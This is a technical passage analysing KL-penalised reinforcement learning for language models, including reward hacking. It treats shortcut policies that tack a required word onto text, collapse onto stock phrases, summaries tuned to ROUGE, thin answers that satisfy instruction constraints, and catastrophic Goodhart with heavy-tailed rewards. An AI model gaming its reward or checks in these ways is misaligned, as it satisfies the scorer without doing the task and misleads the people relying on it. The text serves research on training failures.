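If the problem is that the reward treats natural and unnatural texts alike, an obvious remedy is to make it depend on how natural the text is. The version of REINFORCE in the last column of the table, which also produced the sentence about journalism, gives a passing text x a reward of π₀(x) instead of 1. This reward ranks passing texts in the same order as Bayes' rule would.

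The reward now separates the ridge sentence from the committee sentence, and the texts in the last column are mostly fluent, but the output collapses almost completely. Khalifa and colleagues explain that many texts can share the top reward under the plain rule, whereas usually only one passing text has the highest probability. The policy that maximises the average reward writes that text every time. In the runs for "Canada", "restaurant" and "Vampire", a single text made up all 10,000 samples.

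The winning texts are web forms, questionnaires and standard notices. GPT-2 learned from web pages, where wording of this kind recurs exactly, so it can predict each next token with confidence. No ordinary sentence about a restaurant is as probable, because it could continue in many ways and the probability is divided among them. As with the imaginary policy, a family of good texts loses to one stock phrase. Under the plain reward, this outcome depended on the path training took, but here it is the best possible policy.

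For "Wikileaks" and "amusing", the printed texts don't contain the required word, so this version apparently failed to learn those rules. The rarity of the words alone doesn't explain the failure, since "Vampire" is about as rare as "Wikileaks" and that run collapsed completely. Chance may have played a part, because when so few samples pass, a run depends heavily on which passing samples it draws early.

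The plain reward produced somewhat varied texts that were mostly nonsense, while the reward that included probability produced good English with almost no variety. Khalifa and colleagues also tested a KL penalty and their own method in the same experiments.

In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) describe the general problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which the policy loses the distribution it started with. For example, a model trained only to avoid toxic text can end up producing a single sequence that is not toxic but makes no sense. They add that it is very difficult to write a complete reward by hand, including fluency.

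### Summaries and code

Researchers had met the problem before GPT-2 existed. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news, using about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Their score was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE is graded rather than pass or fail, but it is still a simple program that doesn't check whether the text is readable.

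Their method is close to REINFORCE with a baseline. For each article, the model produces one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable next word. Training makes the sampled summary more probable if its ROUGE score is the higher of the two, and less probable if it is the lower. They compared this with ordinary supervised training on the human summaries, and with a mixture of the two objectives.

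| Training | ROUGE-1 (single words) | ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone scored highest on two of the three measures, but human readers found its summaries the least readable. The model trained on a mixture of ROUGE and a supervised objective scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 but produced better summaries. Paulus and colleagues had expected something like this, noting that a model can raise its ROUGE score without writing more readable or relevant summaries. They added the supervised objective because it rewards the model for predicting human text word by word.

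The size of the trade-off varied with the data. On New York Times articles, the mixture scored only 0.2 points lower on ROUGE-1 than training on ROUGE alone (47.03 against 47.22), and both scored about 3 points higher than supervised training. Supervised summarisers of the time, trained without reinforcement learning, also often repeated phrases on long articles. Paulus and colleagues blocked their model from writing the same three-word sequence twice in a summary.

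For code, a natural rule is that the program must compile, and *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints* (2021) uses this as its constraint. The easy way to pass differs from the one in the word experiments, because compiling depends on the absence of errors. Suppose each line has a 2% chance of containing an error that prevents compilation. A 50-line program then compiles 36% of the time, a 5-line program compiles 90% of the time, and an empty file always compiles. A policy could raise its pass rate by learning to write more accurate lines, but this takes a different correction for each kind of error. It could also raise the probability of the token that ends the program, which helps after almost any line.

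The measured results in this section come from models that are very small by current standards, and initial pass rates on the word rules were 0.7% or less. The expected update is the same for a model of any size. But a larger model that already follows most instructions starts much closer to a full score, so these runs are poor evidence of how often or how badly it would degenerate.

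## Adding a divergence penalty: the policy it aims for

Plain REINFORCE gives every policy with a perfect pass rate the same score, however strange its texts are. A KL penalty breaks these ties in favour of policies that stay close to the reference model. Training then maximises

F(π) = average reward of π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The penalty weight, β, is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. Suppose β is 0.1 and two policies both write "amazing" in every text, which gives each a reward of 1. If one has a divergence of 7 nats and the other 20, their scores after the penalty are 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and 1 − 2 = −1.

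To use this objective, REINFORCE only needs a different reward for each text:

R(x) = r(x) − β · ln( π(x) / π₀(x) )

F(π) is the average of R(x) over the policy's texts. Unlike r(x), R(x) changes as the policy changes, but this adds only a multiple of Σ π(x) ∇ log π(x) to the gradient. That sum is 0, which is also why a baseline doesn't change the average gradient.

The penalty depends on how much more probable a text has become, not on how odd it is. Suppose training has made the ridge sentence 100 times as probable as before and the committee sentence 5,000 times as probable. With β at 0.1, the reward after the penalty is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54 for the ridge sentence and 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 for the committee sentence. If both had become 100 times as probable, both would get 0.54, although one is much worse English.

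### Melodies, molecules and GPT-2

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used this objective to fine-tune recurrent neural networks, an older type of sequence model. One network generated molecules written as strings of characters, and another composed melodies, with rewards based on rules of music theory. Jaques and colleagues did not fully trust hand-written rewards and wanted the network to keep most of what it had learned from real music, so they kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and penalised divergence from it. They divided the reward by a constant c instead of multiplying the penalty by β, but the two forms have the same optimum if c equals β. Raters in their study found the resulting melodies more pleasing than the pretrained network's.

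They also tried a simpler method, which adds the log-probability under the frozen copy to the reward. The difference is easy to see if we split the penalty in two:

R(x) = r(x) + β · ln π₀(x) − β · ln π(x)

The simpler method has only the first two terms, so its best policy always writes the highest-scoring text. The version of REINFORCE that multiplied the reward by the text's probability behaved similarly, producing 10,000 copies of a web form. The third term lowers the reward of a text as the policy writes it more often, so the best policy spreads its probability over many texts.

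Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Their reward came from a second model trained to imitate human judgements. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. In their style experiments it was also part of the task, because people judged only the style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. The word rule needs the penalty for a similar reason, since the scorer checks only for "amazing" and the text must stay close to the reference model's to remain normal English.

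### Deriving the penalised optimum

Suppose for now that the policy can be any probability distribution over texts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best one:

1. Write the objective as a sum over texts, and add a term that forces the probabilities to sum to 1: Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) + λ (Σ π(x) − 1).
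2. Differentiate with respect to the probability of a single text x, and set the result to zero: r(x) − β (ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1) + λ = 0.
3. Solve for the log-probability: ln π(x) = ln π₀(x) + r(x)/β + a constant, which is the same for every text.
4. Take the exponential, and choose the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The result is the penalised optimum:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β )

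Step 2 also implies that every text has the same penalised reward R(x) at the optimum, so moving a little probability from one text to another gains nothing. For "amazing", with a pass rate of 0.001 before training and β at 0.1, Z is about 23. A passing text becomes 957 times as probable as it was before training, so its penalised reward is 1 − 0.1 · ln 957 = 0.31. A failing text becomes 1/23 as probable, so its penalised reward is 0 + 0.1 · ln 23 = 0.31.

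A zero derivative does not prove that this is the maximum. For that, we can insert the formula for π\* into KL(π ‖ π\*), which gives KL(π ‖ π₀) − (average reward)/β + ln Z. Multiplying by β and rearranging yields

F(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the only maximum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that any policy falls short of the best possible score by exactly β times its divergence from π\*. In the example, the best score is 0.314 and GPT-2 scores 0.001 before training, so it starts 3.13 nats away from π\*. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore equivalent to moving the policy towards a known distribution. Work on training models to reason, such as *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*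 (2026), uses the same equivalence.

### The reward as evidence

The formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' rule, with a prior multiplied by a likelihood and divided by a constant. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the penalised optimum as a posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood, which represents the evidence from the reward.

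We can turn the reward into a probability only if it never exceeds 0, so we subtract 1 from every reward in the word rule. This leaves π\* unchanged because Z changes by the same factor. The likelihood is then 1 for a passing text and e^(−1/β) for a failing one.

The same arithmetic applies to a medical test. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test detects every case but also wrongly flags 0.67% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only a 13% chance of having the disease, because the healthy people who are flagged outnumber the sick. The term e^(−1/β) corresponds to the test's false-positive rate. With β at 0.2, it is 0.67%, so the penalised optimum for "amazing" also has a pass rate of 13%. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.0045%, and the pass rate is 96%. In this analogy, the reward is evidence, and a smaller β makes that evidence stronger.

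The factor π₀(x) in the formula for π\* also supplies the term that Yoon and colleagues found missing from a reward that only checks the constraint.

Korbak and colleagues think this explains why the penalty works. They argue that reinforcement learning without it leads to degenerate text, whereas methods that match a target distribution work well even when they are not reinforcement learning. They also distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate it in training. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends the idea to pretraining, where a model can learn from the start to imitate text conditioned on the text's score.

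### What happens to odd texts

Under a 0/1 rule, exp(r(x)/β) is e^(1/β) for texts that pass and 1 for texts that fail, so the optimum multiplies the probability of every passing text by the same factor. If the ridge sentence was 500 times as probable as the committee sentence before training, it is still 500 times as probable at the optimum.

The same holds for stock phrases. In the earlier example with 96 passing texts, plain REINFORCE raised the most common text's share of the passes from 5% to 99.9%. At the penalised optimum, that share stays at 5% for any value of β.

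The optimum also limits how common any single text can become. With a pass rate of 0.001 before training, it multiplies the probability of a passing text by at most 1,000, however small β is. A sentence that GPT-2 wrote once in a billion samples can therefore appear at most once in a million. The optimal policy could not produce the 10,000 identical samples seen in some of the earlier runs unless the reference model already concentrated nearly all its passes on one text.

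But the same factor applies to bad passes. Suppose again that 95% of the GPT-2 texts with "amazing" use the word sensibly. The table shows what 10,000 texts would contain on average.

| | GPT-2 before training | Penalised optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Amazing" used sensibly | 9.5 | 9,088 |
| "Amazing" used badly | 0.5 | 478 |
| No "amazing" | 9,990 | 434 |

Bad passes are 957 times as common as before, but still only 5% of all passes. The penalty therefore prevents the policy from satisfying the scorer in degenerate ways only to the extent that the reference model passes naturally. It contains no information about quality beyond what is in the reference model's probabilities.

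### Pass rates and the least possible cost

Let A be the reference model's pass rate. The odds of passing are A/(1 − A) before training, and the optimum multiplies them by e^(1/β). The new pass rate is therefore

A · e^(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A · e^(1/β) )

For "amazing", the odds start at 1 to 999. With β at 0.2, the factor is 148, so the odds become 148 to 999, a probability of about 13%. The table gives results for "amazing", the rarer word "amusing", and a rule that the model already satisfies half the time.

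| β | Factor on the odds | "Amazing" (A = 0.001) | "Amusing" (A = 0.00006) | A = 0.5 | Divergence for "amazing" (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.016% | 73% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.9% | 99.3% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 57% | 99.995% | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.9998% | 99.997% | practically 100% | 6.9 |

Dymetman (2026) derives these formulas in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and shows that the penalised optimum has the smallest divergence possible at its pass rate. Any policy that includes "amazing" 96% of the time must therefore have a divergence of at least 6.4 nats.

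A pass rate of 100% requires a divergence of at least −ln A. The policy that achieves this minimum gives failing texts zero probability and scales up the probabilities of passing texts by the same factor until they sum to 1. For "amazing", the minimum is 6.9 nats, the same as in the earlier two-outcome example. For "amusing" it is 9.7 nats, and for a rule with A = 0.5 it is only 0.7 nats.

This minimum explains why the pass rate for "amazing" rises so sharply between β = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Passing every time raises the reward by about 1. At β = 0.2, the penalty for doing so is at least 1.38, more than the gain, so most texts at the optimum still lack the word. At β = 0.1, the minimum penalty is 0.69, less than the gain. The pass rate is 50% at about β = 0.145, where the minimum penalty equals the gain.

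The minimum also determines the highest pass rate possible at a given divergence. In their experiments with a penalty, Khalifa and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target of 6 nats. At 6 nats, the best possible pass rate is about 91% for "amazing" and 68% for "amusing".

### The exact target

Dropping the failing texts and rescaling the rest gives a distribution of its own:

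p(x) = π₀(x)/A if x passes, and 0 if it fails

Dymetman calls this the filtered model because it can be sampled by drawing texts from the reference model and discarding those that fail. This is slow for a rare word, since it takes about 1,000 draws to get one text with "amazing". Khalifa and colleagues explicitly train toward the filtered model.

The filtered model has a pass rate of exactly 1, but the penalised optimum falls short of 1 for any β above 0, because it multiplies the probability of failing texts by 1/Z, which is small but not zero. Khalifa and colleagues draw the policies that always pass as a surface. The filtered model is the point on that surface nearest to GPT-2, and the penalised optimum lies off it.

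How much this matters depends on β. The two distributions give passing texts the same relative probabilities, so they differ only in the share of failures. For "amazing", the penalised optimum's share of failures is 4% at β = 0.1 and about 2 in a million at β = 0.05. As β approaches 0, the penalised optimum approaches the filtered model.

If β is exactly 0, the objective is just the pass rate, so all policies that always pass are equally good. A tiny positive β still makes one of them the best, but only by a small margin, because the scores of two such policies differ by β times the difference in their divergences. That gap shrinks towards 0 along with β.

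Dymetman points out that penalising divergence from the filtered model directly fails for an ordinary language model, which gives every text at least a tiny probability. The filtered model gives failing texts a probability of 0, so KL(π ‖ p) is infinite for every such policy and cannot rank them. Khalifa and colleagues use the divergence in the other direction, KL(p ‖ π), which is finite.

For any policy c that always passes, they also give an exact way to split its divergence:

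KL(c ‖ π₀) = KL(c ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ π₀)

The last term is the unavoidable 6.9 nats, and KL(c ‖ p) is the avoidable part. The policy that always wrote the same 25-token sentence had a divergence of about 75 nats, of which 68 were avoidable. Those 68 nats came from excluding all the other texts that contain the word.

### What the result depends on

The reward must have an upper limit. Otherwise a text's score can be high enough to outweigh any improbability under the reference model, and Z may be infinite if texts can be arbitrarily long. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used the log-odds that a classifier assigned to positive sentiment, a score with no fixed maximum. A 0/1 rule avoids this problem because its score never exceeds 1.

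Passing texts keep their proportions only if their rewards are equal, so an upper limit alone is not enough. If two summaries score 0.40 and 0.41, the optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better one by only 1.1. At β = 0.001 the factor is 22,000, so a trivial difference in score can override a large difference in how natural the texts are. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates a pressure towards collapse, which the KL penalty merely opposes, and that the penalty needs careful tuning. This is a fair description of graded scores, but under a 0/1 rule the exact optimum keeps passing texts in proportion at every β above 0.

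The reference model's passing texts must also read naturally. This is plausible for "amazing", which is common in ordinary English. But if the rule required "amazing" five times in 25 tokens, nearly all the GPT-2 texts that satisfied it would probably be strings of repetitions, and the penalised optimum would reproduce them. Reading a sample of the reference model's passing texts before training would reveal this.

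The right β depends on the reference model's pass rate. Dymetman suggests choosing the desired pass rate μ first and solving for the weight:

1/β = ln( μ/(1 − μ) ) + ln( (1 − A)/A )

For a pass rate of 90%, β should be 0.11 if A is 0.001 but 0.45 if A is 0.5, so choosing β requires a reasonably good estimate of A. At β = 0.2, the pass rate is 13% if A is 0.001, but 41% if GPT-2 writes "amazing" in 4.6 texts per 1,000, as Khalifa and colleagues' larger sample suggests. The Bayesian reading helps little in choosing β, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on such settings.

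Finally, training has to reach the optimum. The derivation allowed the policy to be any distribution, but a real model can represent only some of them. Dymetman notes that even for a single-word rule, it may not be able to represent the filtered model. Among the policies a model can represent, the best one under the objective is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π\*), and the derivation doesn't guarantee that this policy keeps the reference model's proportions.

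## Setting the penalty's weight: when the shortcut still pays

Under a 0/1 rule, lowering β moves the penalised optimum closer to a 100% pass rate and leaves the mix of passing texts unchanged. A very small β may still not be the best choice, because training may not reach the optimum, and a small β shrinks the difference in penalised score between a policy that uses "amazing" well and one that tacks it on.

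### What each way of passing costs

If a policy writes only texts from a certain set, its divergence is at least −ln s nats, where s is the reference model's chance of writing a text from that set. The filtered model, which keeps only the GPT-2 texts that contain "amazing", has a divergence of −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats.

A cruder policy writes the first 24 tokens as GPT-2 would and then always ends with "amazing". If GPT-2 gives the word a probability of 0.00004 as the last token, as in the earlier example with identical positions, the divergence is 10.1 nats. The word may well be rarer there, since few texts break off with a stray adjective. If its probability is one in ten million, the divergence is 16.1 nats. Both figures are below the 19.8 nats of the policy that raised the word's logit at every position, which had a pass rate of 95%.

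Each policy's score in the table is its pass rate minus β times its divergence. The table also includes a policy that uses the word naturally in only 56% of its texts, the rate that Khalifa and colleagues reached when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on examples. That policy's score is calculated with the least divergence possible at that pass rate.

| Policy | Pass rate | Divergence (nats) | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.01 | Score, β = 0.001 |
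|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.1% | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Filtered model | 100% | 6.9 | 0.309 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Natural use in 56% of texts | 56% | 3.2 | 0.242 | 0.528 | 0.557 |
| Word always last | 100% | 10.1 | −0.013 | 0.899 | 0.990 |
| Word always last, at one in ten million | 100% | 16.1 | −0.612 | 0.839 | 0.984 |
| Word raised everywhere | 95% | 19.8 | −1.030 | 0.752 | 0.930 |

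Both shortcuts score lower than the untrained model when β is 0.1, but nearly as high as the filtered model when β is 0.001. At 0.001 the ranking is still correct, but the filtered model beats the policy that always ends with "amazing" by only 0.003.

The filtered model has the highest score of these policies at every β, but that only helps if training can reach it. A policy that uses the word naturally in only 56% of its texts scores higher than the "always last" policy at β = 0.1, about the same at β = 0.063, and much lower at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, even a policy that uses the word naturally in 99.6% of its texts, with no unnecessary divergence, scores slightly below one that tacks it on every time, because the few texts without the word lower its score by more than the penalty for the other policy's extra divergence.

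A β of 0.1 doesn't fully prevent the shortcut either, because a policy can take it some of the time. If training can change only the chance that a text ends in "amazing", the best policy at β = 0.1 ends 47% of its texts that way. That policy scores about 0.06, far below the filtered model but well above the untrained one.

### A sweep of β on an instruction-following model

Yoon and colleagues tested how much a larger β protects quality. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on about 95,000 IF-RLVR prompts, each with one to five constraints, and rewarded each response according to the share of constraints it satisfied. They sampled eight responses per prompt and trained for four epochs. They repeated the run with seven values of β from 0 to 0.05 and tested each model on IFBench, with GPT-5.6 Sol rating quality on the usual scale of 1 to 10.

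Before training, the model had a pass rate of 22.2% and an average quality of 3.98. With the penalty weight β at 0.001, the value used in the main experiments, the pass rate rose to 41.4% but quality fell to 2.16. With β at 0.05, quality stayed at 3.98, but the pass rate was only 23.0%. The larger penalty protected quality but eliminated 96% of the pass-rate gain. The remaining gain of 0.8 percentage points is about two prompts out of 300.

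These figures come from one small model. IFBench also uses kinds of constraint that were not in the training data, so the pass rate on the trained constraints may have risen more than these figures show. But losing nearly all the gain was avoidable, since a different reward in the same paper, based partly on the response's likelihood, reached 28.8% with a quality of 4.01.

A strong penalty can also hinder changes the designer wants. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) show this on a task where the scorer has no obvious shortcut. They trained a small GPT-2 from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits and write out its working, then used reinforcement learning to extend this skill to eight digits. The reward was 1 for a correct final result and 0 otherwise.

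Most of the working followed a pattern the model had already learned. The result depended on a few tokens where the model had to process the extra digit and was prone to treat the number as if it were shorter. With the standard KL penalty, the probability of the right token at these points often rose and then fell back to its starting level. Vassoyan and colleagues think the penalty probably caused the fall. When they reduced the penalty wherever the reference model was uncertain, the right tokens stayed probable and the model solved many more problems. The task is narrow, but it shows why a larger β can do so much harm, since it holds back corrections as well as shortcuts.

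### Why β doesn't carry over between algorithms

Training programs differ in how they scale the reward, where they put the penalty and how they treat length. Each of these changes the effect of β, so a β of 0.001 in this sweep is not equivalent to the same value in the table of scores.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the effect on a 0/1 reward. If the pass rate is p, a passing text gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failing one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). The gap between them is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 31.6 at 0.1%. In plain REINFORCE the gap is always 1. GRPO does not divide the penalty, so a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 0.05 in plain REINFORCE when the pass rate is 50%, and 0.003 when it is 0.1%.

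Mroueh also derives where repeated updates lead if each one reaches its exact optimum. For "amazing", the ordinary objective with β at 1 gives a pass rate of 0.27%. With normalised rewards and the same β, one such update raises the pass rate to practically 100%. Real training is less extreme because it estimates the pass rate p from a small group. In a group of eight, the normalised rewards of a passing and a failing text differ by at most 3.0, when only one text passes or only one fails.

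The penalty can go into the reward or into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *A Comedy of Estimators*. PPO-based training from human feedback usually subtracts the penalty from the reward. Subtracting the plain log-ratio ln(π/π₀), as in the formula for R(x), gives the right gradient on average. If the same log-ratio is placed in the loss, its gradient averages 0, so the penalty has no average effect, however large β is.

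GRPO puts a different estimate of the KL divergence in the loss. For each token, it computes ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This estimate averages to the KL divergence, but Shah and colleagues show that its gradient in the loss is not the gradient of the divergence over whole texts.

We can see how much this matters by again letting training change only q, the chance that a text ends with "amazing". The reward raises the word's logit at a rate of q(1 − q), and GRPO's penalty lowers it at a rate of β(q − 0.00004). The two rates are equal when q is almost exactly 1 − β. With β at 0.1, the policy therefore ends 90% of its texts with "amazing", compared with 47% under the exact penalty. With β at 0.5, it does so in 50% of texts, compared with 0.03% under the exact penalty. This calculation uses the unnormalised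 reward, and normalising it would weaken the penalty further.

Text length can also change the penalty's effective weight. *Generative Reasoning Recommendation via LLMs* (2025) writes GRPO's objective with the reward term averaged over the tokens of a response and the KL term outside that average. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) averages the reward term the same way but removes the KL term for its analysis. For a 25-token text, a β of 0.1 has the effect of 2.5 if a program averages the reward term and sums the penalty, and 0.004 if it does the reverse. Averaging both leaves their balance unchanged for texts of equal length.

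A published value of β is therefore only a starting point for a different program. Running a sweep like the one by Yoon and colleagues, and measuring quality at each value, is a safer way to choose β.

### What KL divergence does not measure

Divergence can be a poor guide to how much worse the text has become.

Repetition is one example. A language model predicts the next token from the text so far, so once a phrase has appeared several times, the model assigns a higher probability to it appearing again. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Even a single repeated token can start a loop in which each repetition makes the next more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that this effect is usually stronger for sentences that were more probable to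 begin with, so a model repeats an ordinary phrase more readily than a random string.

Suppose GPT-2 gives the first "amazing" a probability of 0.00004, the second 0.01, the third 0.2 and each of the other 22 a probability of 0.9. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern in the two papers. A policy that always writes "amazing" 25 times has a divergence of 18.7 nats, and more than half of that comes from the first word. If every "amazing" were as unlikely as the first, the divergence would be 253 nats. At β = 0.001, this policy scores 0.98, slightly less than the filtered model.

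In one run, Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly. They gave passing responses a bonus of up to 0.1 that rose with their average log-probability per token, as measured by the reference model from the request alone. That average rose from −1.50 to −0.68 nats, but the responses' quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Their average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and they became repetitive, with the share of two-token sequences that were unique within a response falling from 71% to 18%. Unlike this bonus, a KL penalty also discourages a policy from writing any one text too often. Still, the result shows that a high probability under the reference model does not guarantee a good answer.

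Shorter responses can also reduce the penalty, because the divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens. If a policy diverges by 0.05 nats per token, the total is 24 nats over 485 tokens and 7.6 over 152. Stopping early adds divergence too, but only once, since no tokens follow. For example, if the reference model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending its response after the first sentence, always ending there adds 6.9 nats.

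In Yoon and colleagues' main run on Qwen3-1.7B, the average response shrank from 485 to 152 tokens. Writing little is also the easiest way to satisfy upper limits and bans, so the reward alone could explain the change. The claim that summed divergence favoured short responses here is an inference from the formula, not a finding from the run.

The reference model may also give the shortcut answer when the prompt includes the constraint, much as DeepSeek V4 Pro did when it wrote five bare numbers. In instruction-following training, the penalty compares the policy with the reference model on this full prompt, so it does little to prevent thin answers that the reference model already gives.

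Suppose that the reference model passes with a good answer 20% of the time, passes with a thin answer 5% of the time and otherwise fails. Of the policies that always pass, the one closest to the reference has a divergence of −ln 0.25, or 1.4 nats, and a fifth of its answers are thin. A policy that gives only thin answers has a divergence of −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats. The extra 1.6 nats lower its penalized score by 0.16 at β = 0.1, but by only 0.0016 at β = 0.001.

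### Paying for every use of the word

So far the scorer has rewarded each text only once. Suppose it instead gives a reward of 1 for each "amazing", perhaps because its author wants enthusiastic reviews and thinks a count is more informative than a yes or no. The optimum still has the form π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)/Z, but r(x) is now the number of times "amazing" appears in x.

Each additional use of the rewarded word multiplies a text's weight by e^(1/β), which is about 22,026 at β = 0.1. If the word starts with a probability of 0.00004 at every position, regardless of the rest of the text, its odds at each position rise to about 22,026 × 0.00004, or 0.88 to 1.

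| β | Chance of "amazing" at each position | Average uses in 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 47% | 11.7 |
| 0.05 | 99.995% | practically 25 |

At β = 0.1, the best policy writes "amazing" about 12 times in 25 tokens. Its divergence is about 101 nats, so the penalty is 10.1, which is less than its average reward of 11.7. Better training would only make the problem worse, because the best policy itself repeats the word. With the 0/1 rule and the same β, the best policy uses the word about once.

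Korbak and colleagues describe β as setting how much reward justifies moving a given distance from the reference model. When the scorer rewards every use of a word, each use can justify a further move. Another "amazing" is worth adding whenever the reference model gives it a probability above e^(−1/β), or 1 in 22,026 at β = 0.1. In real text, repetition raises that probability, so the table probably understates the problem. Rewarding only the first use removes the incentive to repeat the word.

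A reward equal to the share of constraints satisfied, as in IF-RLVR, can't exceed 1, so repetition can't raise it indefinitely. But as with any graded score, a small β lets a small difference in reward outweigh a large difference in naturalness. Suppose a thin response satisfies all four constraints in a prompt and a good one satisfies three. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the thin response against the good one by e^(0.25/0.1), or about 12. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 72 billion.

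### Rewards with heavy tails

A count of words in a 25-token text cannot exceed 25. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards without such a limit and shows that a KL penalty can fail completely. In its model, the measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error.

Their result depends on how common very large values are. Let F̄(x) be the chance that a text from the reference model has a value above x. The distribution is heavy-tailed if

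e^(tx) · F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

A reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. If such a reward has a finite average, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a divergence from the reference model below ε.

The proof constructs the policy by making extreme rewards slightly more common:

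1. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c that is large enough for the target reward.
2. Raise the chance of a reward above t to c/t, keeping the proportions among the texts above t and among those below it.
3. This adds about c or more to the average reward, because each of these texts is worth more than t.
4. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/F̄(t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards 0 as t rises.

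For example, suppose F̄(x) = 1/x³ for large x. Then the chance of a reward above 1,000 is one in a billion. Raising that chance to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average reward and requires a divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of one million, raising the chance from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least about 10 but requires a divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

Such a policy writes almost exactly what the reference model would, except for a rare text with an enormous reward. If the extreme rewards come from the error and the true utility is light-tailed, the average utility stays close to where it started. The reward can then rise without limit while the text gets no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

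This theorem doesn't apply to a 0/1 rule because no text can get a reward above 1. F̄(x) is 0 for every x above 1, so the product in the definition is also 0. A rare text therefore can't raise the average reward much. To raise it by about 0.5, the policy must pass the rule in about half of its texts, which for "amazing" requires a divergence of at least 2.8 nats. The theorem doesn't apply to the count in the previous example either, because that reward also has a maximum. A count with no length limit would be riskier, since each repetition of a word makes another more likely, although any real model has some maximum length.

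But a rule can be unsafe even when the theorem doesn't apply to it, as the policy that always ends with "amazing" shows. Kwa and colleagues also prove that true utility grows without limit as β approaches 0, provided that the tails are light, true utility has no upper limit and the error is independent of it. The word rule meets only the first condition. A natural use of "amazing" has a utility of 1 and an error of 0, while the committee sentence has a utility of 0 and an error of 1, so the error is not independent of utility.

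Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two learned reward models, the kind used to imitate human judgements, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, both for random tokens and for text written by a chat model. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found nothing that would make the construction work. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have produced a divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search did not cover every sequence, so an exploitable one may still exist. But these results suggest that heavy tails are not the usual reason penalised training goes wrong. Dependence between error and utility seems a better explanation.

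### When the reference model is itself an approximation

The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which only approximates the people whose text it learned from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this leaves room for behaviour that none of those people would show. In the simplest case, a person never takes a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy identical to the model then has a divergence of 0 from the model but an infinite divergence from the person.

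Their main argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its training data and gives shorter programs more weight. It has four steps:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out many actions that the person would never take.
2. Reinforcement learning can find these actions and make them common.
3. Policies that get nearly the highest possible reward tend to have short descriptions, such as "maximise this score".
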